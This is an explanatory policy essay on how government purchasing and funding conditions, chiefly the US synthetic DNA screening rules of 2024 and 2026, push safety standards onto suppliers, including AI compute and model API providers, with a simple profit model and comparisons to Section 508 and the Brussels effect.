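# Using purchasing rules to push safety standards onto AI suppliers

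## What a purchasing rule is and how it reaches a supplier

A purchasing rule limits which suppliers a buyer may use or sets terms the buyer must obtain from them. Governments use such rules to change the conduct of firms they do not regulate directly. For example, laboratories order custom synthetic DNA from firms, and some of the sequences they could order belong to dangerous pathogens. No US federal statute requires these firms to screen their orders, but in 2024 the White House put a condition on research money. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health-preparedness office, anyone who took federal life-sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that followed a screening standard.

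DNA makers responded to a rule written for their federally funded customers, although no law addressed the makers themselves. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* noted that recipients of federal research money had to buy from adhering providers, and then declared that the company complied. Eurofins Genomics told its customers about the rule and warned them that the requirements for short strands would tighten from October 2026. These notices do not prove that either company changed how it handles orders, because screening had begun as a voluntary industry practice, as *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recounts.

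### Three parties and the steps between them

The rule-maker is the government body or regulator that writes the purchasing condition. The covered buyer is whoever the condition binds: a federal agency, a contractor, a grantee or a bank. The upstream supplier provides an input to that buyer, directly or through intermediaries. The rule-maker has legal power over the buyer because it pays or supervises the buyer. The buyer has only commercial power over the supplier, in that it can buy elsewhere. Through a purchasing rule, the rule-maker uses its legal power over the buyer to direct how the buyer uses its commercial power over the supplier.

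A purchasing rule starts with a standard and an instruction to buyers. Agencies then have to write the instruction into their funding documents. For example, the Department of Energy's *FAL 2025-03* (2024) is a guidance letter on how the department would apply the 2024 DNA rule to its own life-sciences funding. A laboratory that accepts the money also accepts the condition, so when it next orders DNA it has to find out whether the seller qualifies. The seller changes its practice if it decides that the laboratory's business is worth the cost of screening. Otherwise, it loses that customer and carries on as before.

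Someone then has to check that suppliers comply. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a stricter policy replaced the framework in November 2026, under which NIST, the federal standards institute, will verify the screening services and the health department will keep a public list of qualifying suppliers.

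The formal penalty falls mainly on the buyer. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a laboratory can lose its funding immediately for a violation and become ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A supplier that falls short could lose its place on the list and the customers who depend on it.

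### Four forms of rule

The DNA rule takes the plainest form: the buyer may use only suppliers on a list, or suppliers that meet a stated standard.

A trace-and-disclose rule lets a company buy from anyone but requires it to find out where an input came from and publish the answer. The US Congress ordered such a rule in 2010 for companies whose products contain tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold, because trade in these minerals had funded armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The rule puts pressure on smelters and mines because companies have to ask where the minerals came from, and investors and customers may act on the answers.

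Where the buyer is a contractor, the rule-maker can have it pass terms on to its suppliers through a flow-down clause, which a contractor must repeat in its subcontracts. The procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, gives the example of a 2026 Department of Energy clause on "unbiased AI" that flows down to subcontractors at every tier. She argues that contractors also have reason to pass terms along when no clause requires it, because a supplier's failure can make the contractor's own statements of compliance false. An AI developer that never signs a government contract may therefore still meet the government's terms in an agreement with one of its customers. Bank supervisors similarly require banks to obtain particular rights, such as a right of inspection, from the cloud companies they use.

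An exclusion names suppliers that the buyer must not use. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring intelligence community procurement of domestic United States production of synthetic DNA* directs the Director of National Intelligence to set a policy that bars intelligence agencies from contracting with certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. Exclusions do less than the other forms to improve suppliers' practices, because a supplier can earn a place on an approved list but can do little about an exclusion based on its nationality.

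Rules also differ in how strictly they bind vendors. Tillipman separates a floor, which a vendor must meet to be eligible, from a discriminator, which improves a vendor's rating when the agency compares bids. A discriminator stretches the definition of a purchasing rule, since the buyer may still choose a vendor that doesn't meet it. She thinks discriminators are often more powerful than floors at first, because vendors adapt before anyone announces a mandate, and a discriminator can later become a floor. As evidence, she cites FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, which began as guidance to agencies, became in practice a requirement for selling them cloud services, and was only later written into law.

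### Other kinds of pressure on a supplier

Direct regulation places a duty on the supplier that covers all its sales. NTI wants Congress to regulate DNA providers this way, requiring every provider to screen whether or not the buyer takes federal money. Export controls also bind the seller, but they depend on what it ships, where and to whom. A purchasing rule is addressed to the buyer and leaves the seller free to refuse, so a DNA firm that screens nothing does not break it.

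Liability law mostly applies after harm has occurred. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* discusses *Raine v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death suit that has drawn lawyers' attention to system cards, the documents in which AI developers describe how their systems perform. Plaintiffs and defendants now use these documents to argue over what a company knew and whether its safeguards were adequate. Fear of such a suit may well make a supplier careful. But the supplier has to guess what a court will later find adequate, whereas a purchasing rule should state the standard in advance.

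A consumer boycott looks more like a purchasing rule because the pressure comes from buyers, but those buyers take part by choice and can drop out without penalty.

Sellers can also place conditions on their customers. Goodwin and Salem (2026) recount in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded with an exclusionary purchasing rule, designating Anthropic a "supply chain" risk, which would bar Pentagon contractors from doing business with the company. Tillipman notes that a court had temporarily blocked the designation by June 2026.

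### Contracts, grants and subcontracts

NIST reproduces a definition from federal regulations under which a federal contract obliges a seller to furnish supplies or services and the buyer to pay for them. The definition excludes grants and cooperative agreements. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 2* (2026), part of the main rulebook for government buying, an acquisition has to be for the government's own use. A grant supports somebody else's work, such as a university's research, and a grant condition is a term that the recipient accepts along with the money. The DNA rule for laboratories rests on grant conditions, so the government is controlling how recipients spend the money it gave them rather than buying DNA itself.

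The federal government spends more than $760 billion a year on contracts, with $3.3 billion going to AI capabilities in 2022, according to Schoemaker's *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024). Congress's audit office, GAO, found that agencies had sometimes developed more advanced AI through agreements other than ordinary contracts, outside the federal acquisition regulations. Each route gives the government and the vendor different rights, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), so a condition that binds one AI vendor may be missing from another vendor's deal.

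A subcontract is an agreement between the prime contractor, which holds the government contract, and another firm that supplies part of what the contract requires. The government is not a party to the subcontract, but it may have a say through "consent to subcontract", the Federal Acquisition Regulation's term for a contracting officer's written permission for a particular subcontract. Flow-down clauses give the government more routine influence by requiring the prime contractor to include the government's terms in its agreement with a firm that the government may never deal with.

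### Attestation, assessment and the False Claims Act

A rule-maker needs a way to check whether suppliers meet its standard. One option is self-attestation, in which the supplier signs a statement that it complies. Another is third-party assessment, a check by an accredited body independent of both buyer and supplier. The choice depends partly on cost. Schoemaker reports estimates from a draft Pentagon cybersecurity rule that a self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year and an outside assessment with certification about $37,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the security measures themselves.

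Self-attestation costs little because nobody checks the supplier's claims, so its value depends heavily on what happens to a supplier that lies. In the United States, the consequences come largely from the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for federal money, including false statements of compliance. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, violators owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and typically receive between 15% and 30% of what a successful suit recovers. An employee who knows that a compliance statement is false therefore has a financial reason to report it, which partly makes up for the lack of an inspector.

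The law covers a false statement only if it is made knowingly, so an honest mistake about a vague standard may not count. The statement also generally has to be material, meaning that it bears on the government's decision to pay. Agencies can help establish materiality in advance. For example, Tillipman reports that the Department of Energy's acquisition letter on unbiased AI treats compliance as material to both award and payment. Suppliers who take no federal money themselves can still be liable, because the act also covers those who cause someone else to submit a false claim.

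Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of the record $6.8 billion-plus in settlements and judgments in the year to September 2025. Cases about technical standards make up a small part, though the Justice Department does mention contractors and grantees that knowingly broke cybersecurity requirements. More than $5.3 billion of the total came through whistleblower suits, whose constitutionality is still in dispute. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected one challenge to these suits and sent two others back to the lower court. The law firm expects the issue to reach the Supreme Court. If the whistleblowers lost there, self-attestation would lose much of its backing.

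### Customer checks and the two kinds of AI supplier

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. To reduce financial crime, banks gather information on who uses their services and for what purpose, according to BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety. A KYC rule requires a seller to verify who its customers are, assess their risk, keep records and report suspicious cases. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government ensure that firms renting out computing power adopt KYC schemes.

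These firms are compute providers, which rent out the processors used to train or run AI models. Some AI developers buy chips and build their own data centres, but many rent from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In an example from BlueDot, a compute provider with KYC duties might report a developer that uses far more computing power than its stated project needs.

A model API provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, sells access to an AI model over the internet. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers. The model stays on machines that the provider controls, so the provider can cut a customer off. Its checks would concern what people do with a finished model. For example, it might let an established security firm search a bank's systems for weaknesses but refuse the same service to an unknown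 buyer in North Korea. One company can be both kinds of supplier, and a model API provider is often a customer of a compute provider.

The question for AI is whether conditions on buyers can make suppliers check their other customers. Purchasing rules usually concern what the buyer itself receives, such as a more secure cloud service. But an agency that demands customer checks gains almost nothing if the supplier checks only that agency, because the agency is not the customer of concern. The rule must also cover the supplier's sales to others. That requires an entity-wide condition, a purchasing rule that covers everything a supplier does.

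Tillipman expects contractors to push mostly ordinary obligations onto AI suppliers: provenance, incident reporting, cooperation with audits, separation of data, and limits on training with government data. A supplier could accept all of these and still sell to customers without checking who they are. The standard for synthetic DNA, by contrast, includes customer checks. Hopkins thinks US market-access requirements may spread screening even to other countries through economic incentives. The 2026 policy calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI finds no mechanism to enforce this, so suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone but are not required to.

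## Why a supplier changes its practices for some of its buyers

A supplier with some customers covered by a purchasing rule can comply for everyone, run a split offering (a compliant product line for covered buyers and an unchanged line for everyone else), or refuse to comply. For example, a DNA company with both federally funded and private customers could screen every order, screen only the orders the rule covers, or give up the funded laboratories and screen nothing.

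A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what the choice depends on. It assumes that the supplier picks whichever option earns the most.

### A model of the choice

Let R be the supplier's yearly revenue and m its margin, the share of revenue left as profit before any cost of compliance. Covered buyers account for a fraction s of revenue, the covered share. Compliance has a fixed cost F, for expenses such as software and training, and a running cost k for each unit of revenue handled under the standard. If the supplier applies the standard to everyone, it loses a fraction L of its sales to other buyers because some of them dislike the checks. Splitting, which means applying the standard only to covered buyers, costs an extra D. This might pay for a second ordering system and for staff who work out which customers take federal money.

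| Option | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Refuse | m(1 − s)R |
| Comply for everyone | (m − k)[s + (1 − L)(1 − s)]R − F |
| Split | mR − ksR − F − D |

A supplier that refuses to comply keeps its full margin m, but only on sales to uncovered buyers. If it complies for everyone, it earns the lower margin m − k on all its covered sales and on the uncovered sales it keeps. If it splits, it keeps every customer and pays k only on covered sales, but it also pays D.

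To compare the last two options, take the profit from splitting, leave out D, and subtract the profit from complying for everyone. F drops out because the supplier pays it either way. The term s + (1 − L)(1 − s) equals 1 − L(1 − s), so the difference is:

mR − ksR − (m − k)[1 − L(1 − s)]R = (1 − s)R[k + L(m − k)]

Complying for everyone therefore earns more than splitting when:

D > (1 − s)R[k + L(m − k)]

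The right-hand side is what the supplier saves by not changing its practices for its other customers, who bring in revenue of (1 − s)R. On each unit of that revenue, the supplier avoids the running cost k and the loss of a fraction L of the margin it would otherwise have kept. The supplier treats all its customers the same way when keeping the two groups apart costs more than this saving.

Suppose a DNA company has revenue of $100 million and a margin of 40%, and makes three-quarters of its sales to covered laboratories. Screening costs $3 million to set up and then one cent per dollar of sales, and the company would lose 2% of its other sales if it screened everyone. If it refuses to screen, it loses the covered laboratories and earns 0.4 × 25 = $10 million. If it screens everyone, it earns 0.39 × 99.5 − 3, or about $35.8 million. If it screens only the covered laboratories, it earns $36.25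 million minus D, the added cost of treating the two groups differently. Screening everyone is therefore the most profitable choice once D exceeds about $0.45 million, less than half a percent of revenue.

The result depends heavily on the covered share, as the next table shows with the other numbers unchanged.

| Covered share | Refuse | Comply for everyone | Split | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
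| 5% | 38.0 | 35.3 | 36.95 − D | Refuse, whatever D is |
| 10% | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.90 − D | Split if D is below 0.90, otherwise refuse |
| 25% | 30.0 | 35.4 | 36.75 − D | Split if D is below 1.34, otherwise comply for everyone |
| 50% | 20.0 | 35.6 | 36.50 − D | Split if D is below 0.89, otherwise comply for everyone |
| 75% | 10.0 | 35.8 | 36.25 − D | Split if D is below 0.45, otherwise comply for everyone |
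| 90% | 4.0 | 35.9 | 36.10 − D | Split if D is below 0.18, otherwise comply for everyone |

Even a small cost of splitting is enough to spread the standard to everyone when covered buyers make up most of the supplier's business. If they are only a small part of it, a high cost of splitting makes the supplier leave the covered market instead. This company never complies for everyone if its covered share is below about 12%, and a cloud company with few covered customers could easily be below that share. With the cost of splitting, D, fixed at 1, the company refuses up to a covered share of about 10%, splits between there and about 44%, and complies for everyone above that.

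The fixed cost F affects only the decision to refuse. If a government paid for the screening software, more suppliers would stay in the covered market, but none would gain a reason to screen their other customers. Customers' dislike of the checks has a large effect because, at a 40% margin, losing a customer costs far more than checking one. If L rises from 2% to 10% in the original example, D has to exceed about 1.2 rather than 0.45 before the company screens everyone.

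### Standards that spread beyond their jurisdiction

Legal scholars have studied much the same choice for companies that sell across state or national borders. California has a large market and strict consumer and environmental rules. A company that wants to sell there must meet those rules, and may find it cheaper to make everything to the Californian standard than to run two kinds of production. This is known as the "California effect", a term usually credited to the political scientist David Vogel. In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) builds on this idea, arguing that the European Union now has the same influence worldwide, and calls it the "Brussels effect".

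She sets five conditions for the effect. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. It has to regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. The company's production or conduct also has to be indivisible, which means that legal, technical or economic obstacles stop the company from keeping different standards in different markets.

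Indivisibility corresponds to a high D in the model. Mergers are the extreme case, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the companies had to abandon the deal worldwide, although the US authorities had already cleared it. Genetically modified crops are divisible in principle, but farmers would need separate fields, equipment, storage and shipping containers, so some grow only varieties that the EU has approved. DVDs are easy to divide because region codes let distributors sell different versions in different places.

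One of Bradford's examples also illustrates the covered share. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on US carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese carmakers, who had strong sales there, adapted. She adds that a technical obstacle to dividing a product gives companies a reason to invent a way around it. So D may be high when a rule begins and fall later, and a supplier that at first treats all buyers alike may eventually stop.

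*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to the EU's AI Act as the European Commission proposed it in 2021. In its decision tree, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU market and then whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere. The EU's absolute market size mostly affects the first decision, and its size relative to other markets mostly affects the second. According to the paper, some requirements are much more likely to spread than others. If a company has to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, it can easily show that notice only to Europeans. Risk management and record-keeping are more likely to spread, partly because a company that wanted to avoid them outside the EU might have to develop separate versions of a system from an early stage. Buyers elsewhere may also see compliance as a sign of quality. In the model this would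 make L negative, since applying the standard to everyone would attract customers.

Whether companies behave this way is in dispute. Frankenreiter (2022, *Cost-Based California Effects*) tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites from late 2017 to October 2019, which spanned the start of the EU's strict data protection law, the GDPR. Many US online services changed their policies, but only a small minority extended GDPR-level protection to everyone. Most of those that aligned their policies with the law took steps to limit at least some of the new protections to Europeans. Google and Facebook announced global changes, but Frankenreiter doubts that the cost of separating customers explains such decisions and suggests publicity or a reputation for privacy as possible motives.

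Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found more support for the theory. They compared companies' US-facing and EU-facing websites and found that 75% of sampled firms used the same privacy policy on both, which they consider consistent with high costs of running two standards. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, since a company can publish one policy for everyone and still reserve some rights in it for Europeans. Both studies also rely on what companies say they do with data, which may differ from what they actually do. On this evidence, running two standards is often cheap for an online service, so a rule-maker should not count on suppliers finding it too expensive.

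Scholars also disagree about what Vogel showed. Frankenreiter points out that Vogel attributed the spread of Californian car standards to companies that already had to meet a strict standard and lobbied for similar rules elsewhere, not to the cost of building two kinds of car. Bradford's theory also includes such lobbying, by exporters that have paid to comply and want their domestic competitors to bear the same cost. A purchasing rule could work the same way. DNA companies that screen every order would have a reason to support a law that makes their rivals screen as well, and such a law would end the option of splitting.

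A spillover may also be undesirable. Frankenreiter objects that when costs force a company to apply one standard everywhere, customers outside the strict jurisdiction may get a product that neither they nor the seller wanted. This objection has force for privacy terms, which protect the customer, but is weaker for DNA screening, which protects people who are not party to the sale.

Purchasing rules also differ from territorial laws in how easily a supplier can tell its customers apart. An online service can often guess a visitor's country automatically. A federal agency is just as easy to recognise, but a university laboratory may pay for one order with a federal grant and the next with private money. The supplier would have to ask about each order and record the answers, which raises D.

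### Accessible technology and Section 508

Since June 2001, Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act has required federal agencies to buy and use information technology that people with disabilities can use. According to guidance on the site Corada, contractors need not consider the standards if they do not want to sell to the federal government.

Tillipman argues that the rule nonetheless reshaped the commercial market. Vendors had to document how their products met the standard, and other public bodies and large companies began asking for the same documents. Vendors then found it cheaper to build accessibility into their products than to keep separate federal and commercial lines. In the model's terms, the extra buyers raised the covered share and D was high.

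Ruby (2003), a programme manager in Microsoft's accessibility group, explained in *Federal Regulation Creates Economic Incentives For Competition, Innovation Among Technology Companies* that Microsoft built only one version of each product, so features it added because of Section 508 would reach all its users. She put federal technology spending at about $52 billion a year. Many states and universities were adopting similar purchasing policies. Section 508 seems to have had an effect in Europe too. Ruby quotes a European commissioner's report that a European mobile phone maker had named it as its main reason for considering accessibility.

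This testimony is useful evidence of how companies made the decision, but it comes from a supplier that was pleased with the rule and had led the industry group that designed the rule's paperwork. Companies had other motives too. Ruby also stresses that an ageing population would need accessible products. eWeek's *A Federal Web Accessibility Mandate Generates Corporate Interest* reported, as the rule took effect, that some companies were interested because they expected the government to eventually set standards for private websites. For them, the purchasing rule was mainly a warning of direct regulation.

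A good test would compare the commercial versions of products before and after 2001, for companies with large and small federal sales. Neither Ruby nor Tillipman offers one. Data on websites give a rougher idea of how far accessibility has spread. WebAIM (2025), an organisation that works on web accessibility, ran an automated check on the home pages of the top million sites and found failures on 94.8% of them, down from 97.8% six years earlier. Ott (2026) reports in *This, Still Not for Everyone* that the figure rose to 95.9% the next year, with an average of 56.1 errors per page.

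WebAIM counted an average of 19.6 errors on home pages with .gov addresses and 23.6 on those with .edu addresses, compared with 49.8 for .com. The pattern fits a rule that changed the institutions it covered much more than everyone else, though other disability laws also apply to many governments and universities. It is weaker evidence about Microsoft and other big vendors, because most of the million sites belong to organisations that sell nothing to the US government, and WebAIM tested home pages, not the software companies sell. The rule could therefore have improved major software products even though the web as a whole has hardly changed.

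Federal agencies often fail to get accessible technology themselves, which is a more serious problem for the success story. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, surveys agencies on their compliance. GSA's *Findings* for fiscal year 2025 put average conformance across the government at 1.96 on a five-point scale, and its *Executive Summary* reports that fewer than half of the agencies' most viewed or used items conformed fully. These scores are rough, because agencies leave most of their technology untested and those that test more widely tend to report worse results. Even so, after more than two decades, the rule has not gotten the agencies' own suppliers to comply, let alone the rest of the market.

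GSA's *Findings* on procurement suggest that one reason may be whether the buyer checks what it receives. While 48% of agencies almost always include accessibility requirements in their requests for bids, only 30% almost always check that the products meet them. Agencies also find vendors' claims hard to validate. Better scores on purchasing practice had no meaningful correlation with the accessibility of the technology tested. The Social Security Administration, however, reported full conformance for its most viewed technology, according to GovExec (2026). Ruby had already written in 2003 that the agency sometimes brought products in for hands-on testing before a large purchase.

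### Captive buyers, strong suppliers and weak checks

The model assumes that a supplier loses all its covered customers if it refuses, but in practice those customers may have no alternative. Section 508 has a "best meets" exception for this situation, which lets an agency buy the product that comes closest to the standard when nothing on the market meets it fully. GSA counted 979 such exceptions in force at just eight agencies. These exceptions let agencies keep operating, but they also let suppliers refuse and still make sales. In the worked example, refusing becomes more profitable than complying for all customers once about 86% of covered sales continue despite the refusal. With a covered share of 25%, the figure drops to about 54%.

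A supplier's market power has two opposite effects. It makes refusal safer for the supplier, because the buyer's threat to leave is weaker. But uncovered customers who dislike the checks also cannot easily leave, so L is low and applying the standard to everyone costs less. If L is zero in the worked example, the company screens everyone once D exceeds 0.25. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* likewise predicts that standards will spread more readily in markets with a few large multinational companies. A powerful supplier may also accept a rule only after weakening it. Tillipman observes that government contractors rarely walk away from their customer but do lobby, protest and litigate over its terms.

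The largest omission is that a supplier can cheat by claiming to comply and continuing to sell to covered buyers without doing the work. The form vendors use to describe their products under Section 508 is a self-attestation, and agencies that do not test products have little way to catch a false one.

To add cheating to the model, let q be the yearly chance that someone catches the supplier and P the penalty, and ignore the small cost of the paperwork. A cheating supplier then expects to earn mR − qP, which is 40 − qP in the worked example. Complying for every buyer earns 35.8, so cheating is more profitable unless qP exceeds about 4.2. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 42, which is more than the company's yearly profit. If an inspector would catch the cheating half the time, a penalty of 8.4 is enough. The False Claims Act allows large penalties, but only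 if someone discovers the false statement.

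## Synthetic DNA and the rule to buy only from certified suppliers

DNA makers vouched for their own screening for more than fifteen years before the US government arranged for anyone else to check it. Their history is the closest precedent for customer checks by AI suppliers, because the government pushed DNA makers to check their customers. To meet the standard, a DNA company has to find out who each customer is and what they are ordering.

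### Voluntary screening

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins in 2002, when scientists at Stony Brook made an infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of the smallpox genome for delivery to a house in London. Later that year a federal advisory board recommended tying federal research money to the use of compliant DNA sellers, which is essentially the purchasing rule the White House adopted eighteen years later. At the time, officials preferred voluntary guidelines, which they could revise as the science changed and which required no new regulator.

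Companies were also writing their own rules. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheap method that automatically compared orders with a preselected list of dangerous sequences, without human reviewers. Critics thought it less effective than what many firms already did, and the two companies dropped it within months. That November they and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members agreed to compare every order with reference databases, have an expert review worrying matches, check customers, and keep records for eight years. In October 2010 the federal health department asked everyone selling double-stranded DNA to do similar checks, but its guidance had no legal force.

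The customer checks came to have two levels. A company verifies the identity of every customer, for example by taking an institution's name and address and checking the customer's name against government lists. If the order contains a "sequence of concern", one that could contribute to disease or toxicity, the company also verifies that the customer has a legitimate reason to have it. Federal guidance from 2023 gives examples of warning signs, such as a stated use that doesn't fit the customer's job.

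A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found that compliance with voluntary screening was widespread, and by one estimate the consortium's members came to handle about 80% of global DNA synthesis. But the price of DNA kept falling while expert reviewers stayed expensive. Respondents to a 2020 consultation told the health department that screening made up a much larger share of the cost of short strands than before.

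The 2015 report also explained that a purchasing rule might help because federal grantees and contractors made up a very large part of the US market for double-stranded DNA. If those buyers could use only compliant sellers, companies would have a strong incentive to comply. California adopted a mild version in 2022, with a law that requires its state university system to write purchasing guidance on synthetic DNA. A stricter Maryland bill would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day, but it never reached a floor vote.

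### Self-attestation and the gap that followed

The 2024 framework turned the federal guidance into a condition of research funding, due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Suppliers had to screen orders, verify the legitimacy of customers who bought sequences of concern, and report suspicious purchases. The same customer check applied to buyers of benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Suppliers had to keep records for at least three years, less than half as long as the consortium already required of its members.

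Buyers had little evidence of a supplier's compliance beyond the supplier's own statement. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* listed companies that had attested to compliance and provided a sample form for suppliers to sign. The Center explained that suppliers could choose any commercial, open-source or in-house screening software but were to apply NIST standards where these existed. Molecular Assemblies' attestation is a few sentences long and includes a promise to update the statement if the company's compliance changes.

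President Biden's executive order had told NIST to develop specifications for screening and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests. According to Epstein and colleagues, neither agency had produced them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A buyer could therefore confirm that a supplier had signed a statement, but had no official test result to check it against.

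On 5 May 2025, nine days after the funding condition was due to start, Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The same order called for a strategy to extend screening to research without federal money. ASPR posted a notice on its framework page that agencies would revise or replace the rule, but the replacement came 15 months late. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues reported that academic researchers disagreed about which rules applied in the meantime. Some thought the 2023 guidance was still in effect, while others thought the 2024 framework had replaced it and nothing had yet replaced the framework.

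A funding condition that rests on executive policy can be removed as quickly as it was introduced. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), a policy group's advice to the White House science office, called for Congress to write the requirement into law because "policy whiplash" between administrations could undermine the incentive to adopt screening. The worry is reasonable because a supplier pays for software and trained staff at the start and earns the money back from covered customers over several years, so it has less reason to invest if the rule may soon disappear.

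### What tests of suppliers found

The best-known test of screening took place while it was still voluntary. In May 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that they had ordered DNA from 38 suppliers and that 36 had shipped pieces from which someone could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test shipped the material, which means 24 of the 25 other suppliers did too. In this small sample, members were about as likely to ship it as non-members.

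The consortium called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders were affiliated with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. Zakaria and colleagues, by contrast, describe the buyer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. If the consortium is right, the test is less useful as evidence that software misses dangerous sequences than as evidence of how much a respected name reassures a seller. It would still be a useful finding about customer checks, because it would leave open how well the companies confirmed that the affiliation was real and covered this order.

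Interviews give a more favourable picture, though they rely on companies' own accounts. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies that screen orders and found that they treated every order as potentially dangerous until it passed the checks. Screening methods varied widely between companies, which Kane and Parker attributed to a lack of standardised oversight.

Tests have already improved screening software. In October 2025, a team that included scientists from Microsoft and the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and IDT showed that AI protein-design tools could produce sequences that some screening programs missed. The team then helped develop a patch, and in a second attempt the software flagged all but 3% of the malicious orders. Customer checks are harder to improve this way because there is no agreed right answer to test against. Zakaria and colleagues observe that the criteria for a legitimate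 customer are often qualitative and open to interpretation.

None of these studies compares suppliers before and after a funding condition took effect, so they cannot show whether such a condition changes behaviour. But they do show why a rule-maker might not want to rely on self-attestation. The consortium's members could all have signed the 2024 statement in good faith, yet 12 of the 13 tested had shipped the material. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, a research consortium's plan for tests in 2024 and 2025, proposed varying both the customer and the sequence. Such a test could show whether failures came from weak customer checks or weak software.

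### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also called NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. Institutions that take federal life-sciences money, directly or through another recipient, must get any synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The table compares the policy with the two earlier federal documents.

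| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Condition of federal funding | Condition of federal funding |
| Length that triggers screening | 200 nucleotides, double-stranded DNA only | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who vouches for the screening | Nobody | The supplier | NIST verifies the screener |
| Records | 8 years | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
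| Benchtop machines | Not covered | Checks on who buys them | New machines must also refuse unauthorised jobs |

A nucleotide is one chemical letter of DNA or RNA. Under the 2010 guidance, a supplier had to be able to find dangerous stretches as short as 200 nucleotides inside a longer order.

The biggest change is that a supplier must now send orders to a screener that NIST has verified, rather than choose its own screening software and declare it adequate. NIST will also write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and red-team both screeners and suppliers by probing them for weaknesses. In the cheating model above, red-teaming raises the chance of detection, which was low under self-attestation.

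The supplier still has to verify its customers and report concerns it cannot resolve. But according to NTI, the screener now reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so the decision no longer rests entirely with a company that might not want to report its own customer. Epstein and colleagues note that companies have found reporting customers difficult because they need customers to trust them with valuable designs. According to the CITI Program, the eight-year records must include interactions with customers, and a manufacturer and a reseller may meet the conditions jointly.

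Benchtop machines pose a problem for a purchasing rule, because the buyer orders once and can then make DNA for years. The 2024 framework covered the sale of the machine. The new policy also requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

The policy ties compliance to federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which should make it easier to show that a false statement was material. The laboratory bears the formal penalties, including up to five years without federal funding. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026), summarising a report in *Science*, puts the phase-in period at 340 days, ending in October 2027, and nobody can measure whether the policy works until then.

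### Whether a certified supplier must screen everyone

The policy's reach depends heavily on whether an Adherent Supplier must screen all its orders or only those from federally funded customers. NTI's summary supports both readings. NTI lists screening "every order of 50+ nucleotides" among the conditions for certification, which seems to cover all of a supplier's customers. But it also concludes that nothing requires a supplier with both federally funded and other customers to screen everyone.

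The narrower reading is more likely. The policy, as NTI quotes it, only "encourages" applying screening to all orders, which would hardly be needed if certification already required it. The CITI Program describes the duty as covering "applicable orders", so some orders may fall outside it. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT scientist who co-wrote the 2024 test, told *Science* he hoped the policy would push companies to screen all their customers, which suggests he does not think it requires them to. The health department could settle this when it sets up the list of suppliers by stating whether a company can be listed if it does not screen private orders.

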